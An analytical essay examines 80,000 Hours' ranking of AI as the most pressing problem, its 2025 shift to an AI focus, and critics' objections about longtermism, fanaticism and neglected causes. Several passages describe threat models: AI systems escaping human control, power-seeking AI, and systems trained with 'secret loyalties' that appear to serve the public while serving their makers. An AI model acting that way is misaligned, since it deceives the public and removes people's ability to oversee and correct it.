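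They also disagreed about whether to wait or act when unsure. Todd first thought that patience keeps more options open. Koehler's intuition was the opposite, because failing to prevent a catastrophe now seemed to her a worse mistake than acting too early. Todd then granted that extinction would be the ultimate loss of options, and said he was unsure whether the argument favored waiting or acting.

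The practical difference can be small. Using a model by the economist Philip Trammell, Todd estimated that someone who thinks the next century is unusually influential should spend a couple of per cent of their resources each year on direct work. A patient longtermist might spend a percentage point less. Only someone who thinks the next decade is unusually influential would spend about 10% a year. When someone expects powerful AI to arrive can therefore matter more to their rate of spending than whether they are a longtermist.

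### Testing the list

*Our list of the most pressing world problems* names the premises that 80,000 Hours considers its most controversial, so readers can see how far the ranking depends on them. 80,000 Hours expects AGI to transform the world, perhaps soon. It concentrates on existential and catastrophic risks because of their scale, and it gives weight to all future generations. It is also relatively willing to work on problems where nobody can be sure of making any difference.

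If one rejects all of these, AI stands out less, and factory farming and global health become higher priorities. If one also rejects moral concern for animals, global health might come first. These would be large changes, since in September 2026 the site's menu, shown on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, still put factory farming, global health and climate change last among its seven core problems.

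But 80,000 Hours thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top of its list even without longtermism, because of the danger to people alive today. This applies to someone who ignores future generations and animals but still expects transformative AI as early as 2030.

80,000 Hours says fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI. If together they reduced the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save 8 million lives in expectation, or roughly 800 each. Todd's graduate who donates throughout a career would save about 90 at GiveWell's cost per life, which is close to what each AI worker would save if the reduction were only a hundredth of a point. But an extra person may achieve less than the average, and nobody can measure whether the work lowers the risk by a tenth of a point, has no effect, or even raises it. Someone who wants reliable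 evidence of impact might therefore still choose global health.

The example with people alive today also leaves out the common position of caring about animals now but giving little weight to the far future. Trillions of farmed animals are alive today, compared with 8 billion people, so someone with this view could easily rank factory farming first, even if AI is as dangerous as 80,000 Hours fears.

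In the 2020 conversation, Todd similarly asked what he would do if longtermism were wrong. He wasn't sure he would turn to global health or factory farming. He might instead follow conventional economists, who count costs and benefits over hundreds of years but discount later ones. He could imagine climate change, pandemics or AI ranking first on that view. Koehler took this to mean some of the recommendations might be fairly robust. She also thought near-termists might want to work where they can get feedback on whether they are succeeding, which is difficult when the goal is a thousand years away.

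This is a useful check on how sensitive the order is, but it isn't a method for handling moral uncertainty. A method would need a weight for each view and a way to combine them. One option is to average an action's value across moral views, weighted by how likely each view is to be right. Suppose someone is 90% confident that only the 8 billion people alive now matter, and 10% confident that another trillion future people matter just as much. On average, preventing certain extinction would then be worth 108 billion lives, with about 93% of that coming from the view this person thinks is probably wrong. If they also give some weight to Meacham's theory, part of the sum could turn negative, because extinction might be the better outcome on that theory.

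Some people will see this as a good reason to act like a longtermist while doubting longtermism, and others as a reason not to add up lives across moral theories at all. 80,000 Hours does not choose between these responses on its list. A reader who is only fairly confident that future people matter can find out which problems to prioritise if future people matter and which if they don't, but still has to decide how to split a career between the two sets of problems.

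## Why AI was put first, and the dispute over the 2025 decision

80,000 Hours has called AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. In March 2025 it also decided to put most of its own new effort into AI. People often argue about the ranking and the decision together, but someone can accept the ranking and still think the decision was a mistake, and one of the decision's best critics worked on AI full-time.

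In its announcement, 80,000 Hours said it would keep its existing articles online but do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. Staff would judge new projects by how much they helped AI go well, so they could still cover subjects such as pandemics, which AI could make more likely. About 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and the team now expected about 80% of episodes to focus on it over the next two years. The job board set a higher bar for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours still didn't think that everyone trying to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

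### The case for ranking AI first

AI could cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives the examples of people losing control of the future to highly intelligent AI systems, and a dangerous group using such systems to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else.

Few people work on preventing this, though the number depends on who is counted. An earlier profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that there were around 300 worldwide. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours now estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend and limiting the damage if they don't. It thinks many other AI risks have only tens of people working on each. It estimates that a few thousand people work on all the most important challenges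 from AI, and the figure of fewer than 10,000 covers an even broader group.

By the organisation's own formula, this growth should have reduced AI's lead. If the 300 and the 1,000 people were doing roughly the same kind of work, the field has more than tripled, and with logarithmic returns one more person now achieves less than a third as much as before. That drop is about one point on the old scoring scale, on which AI led global health by more than six points in 2016, so it would not change the order by itself. Other evidence has strengthened the case for AI. In a newer profile of power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours says that powerful systems will probably arrive sooner than it once thought, and that experiments give the worries some support, though the evidence is "far from definitive".

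80,000 Hours also argues that AI could change almost every other problem. Companies already use it to make factory farming more efficient, as one reader of the announcement pointed out, and most of the individuals AI affects may be animals. This is a good reason for people in every field to think about AI, but a weaker reason to leave their fields. Someone who knows how poor countries' health systems work may be the right person to make sure those countries benefit from AI.

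### Why the decision came in 2025

By 2025, 80,000 Hours had changed its view of when AGI might arrive. It thought companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that people had a chance to influence how that went before laws and norms were in place. It also said it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

Part of its evidence was a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Cody, a staff member, said the forecast date for AGI was about 2056–2058 in March 2022 and had since moved to 2030. A reader called David objected that the question set too low a bar. A system could count as AGI by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a human. None of these tests required working on a task for days or weeks, which the models of the time did badly. Niel Bowerman,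 the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had cited it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

The forecast slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, as Bouchard (2025) noted in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*. But David's doubt about longer tasks is now much less convincing, because by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That doesn't yet cover most intellectual work, so AGI by 2030 is still a forecast, but it is easier to believe than when 80,000 Hours made its decision.

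Short AI timelines are also a problem for an organisation whose readers are often students. In a 2023 discussion of the same issue, one commenter estimated that an 18-year-old would usually need at least five years to start contributing to AI safety. If the next ten years are the ones that matter, half of them would be over by then. Koehler hoped the new focus would attract older people, who might respond more to urgency, but she thought it could plausibly shrink the audience overall.

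### The list after June 2025

80,000 Hours revised its problem list three months after the announcement. Its new entry on AI-enabled power grabs covers cases where a company, a government or an army uses AI to take control. One worry is that developers could train AI systems to have *secret loyalties*, so that the systems appear to serve the public but advance their makers' interests. 80,000 Hours wasn't sure how likely or severe such power grabs would be, but it thought so few people were working to prevent them that one more might do even more good there than on AI takeover. It also acknowledged that the problem might look less pressing after more study, or might add little danger if people solved the others on the list.

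Some of the other changes were about presentation. 80,000 Hours removed the separate entry for nuclear weapons because it now treats them as part of great power conflict. It also removed three "meta" problems, which are about getting better at solving other problems: building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making, and research into global priorities. It still considers them very important, but had never quite known how to rank them against problems like pandemics. The list is clearer without them, but readers can no longer see how research into global priorities, which tied for first on the organisation's early scored list, compares with the other problems.

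Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 ranking, with power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Pandemics rank high because of their possible death toll and because little money is spent on preventing them. Factory farming, global health and climate change still ranked at the bottom of the core problems in September.

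Factory farming scores well on each part of the formula. By the organisation's figures, it kills around a trillion animals a year, and philanthropists spend only about $400 million a year on ending it. One campaign for cage-free eggs cost about $85 million over ten years and spared around a billion chickens from cages. Factory farming ranks below AI mainly because 80,000 Hours expects it to matter much less to the long-run future.

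Global health has cheap, proven treatments, but it has large aid budgets, and its benefits go mostly to people alive now. Climate change comes last, partly because 80,000 Hours doesn't expect it to end civilisation. The career guide combines one of the most pessimistic economic estimates, a 30% loss of world output, with 75 years of growth at 2.5% a year. People would then be about four times richer than today instead of six. This is a fair reply to someone who expects collapse, but it assumes that growth continues, and the average doesn't show what would happen in the poorest countries, which 80,000 Hours agrees would suffer most. 80,000 Hours also stresses that even the problems near the bottom of its list are far more pressing than those most people work on.

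### Does ranking AI first require fanaticism?

The March announcement disappointed Zach Groff, who worked on AI and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism. He argued that putting existential risk above animal welfare and global health seems to require longtermism, and perhaps *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a large benefit that is nearly certain. A fanatic would give up saving 1,000 people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion, since the gamble saves 10,000 on average. Groff thought a central organisation should give some weight to causes that don't depend on such reasoning. He also worried about losing people, because about 30% of effective altruists in a survey said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause.

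Koehler replied that it wasn't certain or obvious that AI was the most pressing problem, but that it was her best guess and the organisation's. She thought the existential risks from AGI were high enough that one needn't be a fanatic to put them first, especially if one includes lasting changes for the worse that fall short of extinction. She added that putting them first might require caring to some extent about possible future beings.

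A high risk doesn't fully answer the objection, because whether a bet is fanatical depends on the chance that one's own work makes the difference. Suppose again that 10,000 people together reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, each of them has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing it. That is tiny, but the group's chance is one in a thousand, and plenty of people buy insurance against less likely events. For an organisation that advises thousands of people, the group's chance seems more relevant. So on these numbers, Koehler is right that AI work needn't be a fanatical bet.

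Groff's point about longtermism is harder to answer, particularly for animals. On the same assumptions, each AI worker saves about 800 people alive today in expectation. Todd's graduate, who gives away about $300,000 over a career, could instead spare about 3.5 million hens from cages at the past campaign's average cost. Someone who thinks sparing 4,400 hens does as much good as saving one person would find the two options about equal, and anyone who values hens more would choose the hens. Future campaigns may well cost more, and the tenth of a point is only an assumption. Still, Koehler comes close to granting Groff's point in the remark about future beings.

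Other readers thought Groff was overcomplicating the matter, because nobody needs longtermism to want to stop AI from killing their children. He agreed that existential risk matters without longtermism, but his claim was about how the next dollar or career can do the most good. One reader did try to compare costs, guessing that a few billion dollars a year spent campaigning for a pause in AI development might buy extra years for everyone at about $1 per year of healthy life. If there were only a 1% chance that the money bought a year people would otherwise have lost, the cost would be about $100 per year of healthy life. That is roughly twice the cost through GiveWell's charities, which would be $50 per year if a $3,000 donation gives a child another 60 years.

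Groff said that AI was his best guess too. He found Koehler's argument reasonable and disagreed only mildly, but he thought it plausible that the case for AI required fanaticism, and for that reason he didn't think an organisation that started out general should overwhelmingly prioritise it. They were now mostly disagreeing about how 80,000 Hours should act on a best guess they shared. Koehler hoped that the wider movement would continue to work on many problems. This is a good answer if other organisations can cover what 80,000 Hours drops, since a movement can work on many problems without every organisation in it doing so.

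### Whether someone else could do the old job

A reader called Rocky doubted that smaller projects could quickly replace 80,000 Hours' 13 years of experience, its search rankings and the trust people had in it. Rocky agreed that the new direction was valuable, but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name and keep the old organisation going. Another commenter argued that there should be an organisation that gives career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours is the obvious one. Someone replied that the same argument works for AI, because there should be an excellent organisation for AI careers now and 80,000 Hours may be the only group able to provide one quickly.

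These arguments depend on which gap others could fill sooner. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already offered advice on other causes, but they were much smaller than 80,000 Hours. University organisers said they would find it harder to send students to 80,000 Hours before the students had chosen a cause. Since 80,000 Hours had helped bring so many people into the movement, the gap in general advice was probably large.

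Koehler told another reader that she and her colleagues were considering a second website, and joked about calling it "10,000 Hours". She leaned slightly towards changing the existing site instead. Setting up a new organisation would take a lot of time, and she thought that being impartial between causes meant prioritising the most pressing ones and telling readers why. She accepted that the organisation's reputation might suffer if AI progressed slowly, though she thought slow progress would probably be better for the world. She had also reviewed the announcement before it was published, and wished she had done more to show in it that the team was aware of the downsides.

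Geoffrey Miller criticized the decision from the other side. He saw no credible way for AGI to go well and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign for stopping it. Koehler said that work on how to pause AI fell within the new focus. But she was less pessimistic than Miller about making AI safe, and more doubtful that the whole world could be persuaded to give up such a profitable technology.

### Whether the analysis is finished

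Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a broader criticism in *The soul of EA is in trouble*. He wrote that the organisation was "effectively saying the analysis is done", and would now work out only the details of what to do about AI. He feared that people who adopt AI safety as a means of doing good would forget that goal, like a politician who compromises to win power and never gets round to using it well. He thought that comparing one's work with factory farming from time to time would guard against this, because the suffering there is certain and hard to look at.

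Koehler shared several of his worries but thought he had misdescribed the decision. She said an organisation always needs some proxy for doing good, and 80,000 Hours had moved from aiming for career changes in several areas to aiming to help people make AGI go well. Staff were also still analysing priorities. Bowerman, for example, had recently spent several weeks on which AI problems should come first, including misalignment, coups by people using AI, and the welfare of *digital minds*, meaning AI systems that might have interests. Staff argued about how much these problems differ in importance, and whether people must settle the rights of AI systems before those systems become very powerful. Her own team wanted readers to learn to think about impact as well as AI, even if this made the website more complicated and put some people off.

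Her examples show that a lot of prioritising continues within AI, which matters if the problems there differ as much as she suspects, but not that anyone is still comparing AI with factory farming. The new proxy is also riskier than the old one. If AI turned out to be less pressing than 80,000 Hours thinks, a reader it had helped into pandemic prevention would still be doing useful work, while many of those it had helped into AI might not. Reardon replied that the real question was whether to show readers the process or the conclusion, and he doubted that even Koehler could do both.

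Two years earlier, in June 2023, Koehler (2023) had considered this trade-off in *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*. She favoured a modest shift of the movement's resources from promoting its general principles to particular fields, such as AI safety. Bowerman had worried on the organisation's internal chat that grouping many causes together invited attacks, because it drew attention to the claim that some matter more than others. Koehler didn't find this a strong argument. She thought the attempt to compare causes attracted people, and that it was good for them to face the question.

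She wrote that a larger shift would be justified by greater confidence that some problems are much more pressing than others, or that an AI catastrophe could come soon. The 2025 decision is consistent with that earlier view if the new confidence was justified. But she also named a drawback that applies to it. People who join a movement for doing good in general often stay "up for grabs", so they can still be persuaded later to work on a more pressing problem. If they join a single field instead, the first choice of field matters much more.

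Koehler (2025) argued in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, a September memo written in a personal capacity, that AI work itself needs people who reason openly about morality and change course easily. She compared the field to a start-up testing products, since nobody yet has a method they can simply scale up. She also argued that common sense is little help in deciding whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win the race to AGI. She therefore wanted her team to keep teaching the ideas of effective altruism, now largely to help AI go well. In a footnote, she said it was also valuable to have people who might leave AI work if something more pressing came up.

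One reader, Holly Elmore, replied that the movement had become a recruitment programme for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and that its young members were afraid to disagree with it. Another said that in his experience effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but over 80% of the people on the least glamorous AI safety projects. Both were describing what they had seen and had no data on whether people trained to think flexibly keep doing so once they work in AI.

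### What would change the ranking

80,000 Hours has said that AI progress might level off, the risks might be lower than it believes, or another problem might prove more pressing. In the March announcement, it set a fairly high threshold for reversing course. It also planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but its examples were general, such as new information about where AI is heading.

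In a comment from 2023 or 2024, Koehler wondered how well the organisation was set up to make a change as big as demoting AI, even if it had good reasons to. She called this a good question and wanted to think about it more. The 2025 decision has made the question more pressing. 80,000 Hours will notice if AI stalls, because its staff follow AI closely. It is less likely to notice that some other problem has become more urgent, since it has largely stopped looking and has been hiring people and building an audience for AI.

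Setting a date for a review would help. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) plans to focus on AI for the next five years and then reassess. He also says that if better-than-human AI hasn't arrived within ten years, the chance of it arriving in any later year will fall a lot, because investment can't keep growing so fast.

In 2026 Koehler wrote that shorter timelines made it feel as though there was less time for debate and more need to act quickly, even under a lot of uncertainty. She thought it was reasonable to be sad about this but also legitimate to respond to it, because the movement had always been about doing good as well as thinking about it. A long debate could use up most of the time available if AGI arrives around 2030. But if AGI doesn't arrive around then, many readers will have chosen careers during the years when 80,000 Hours was doing the least to check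 whether AI should still come first.
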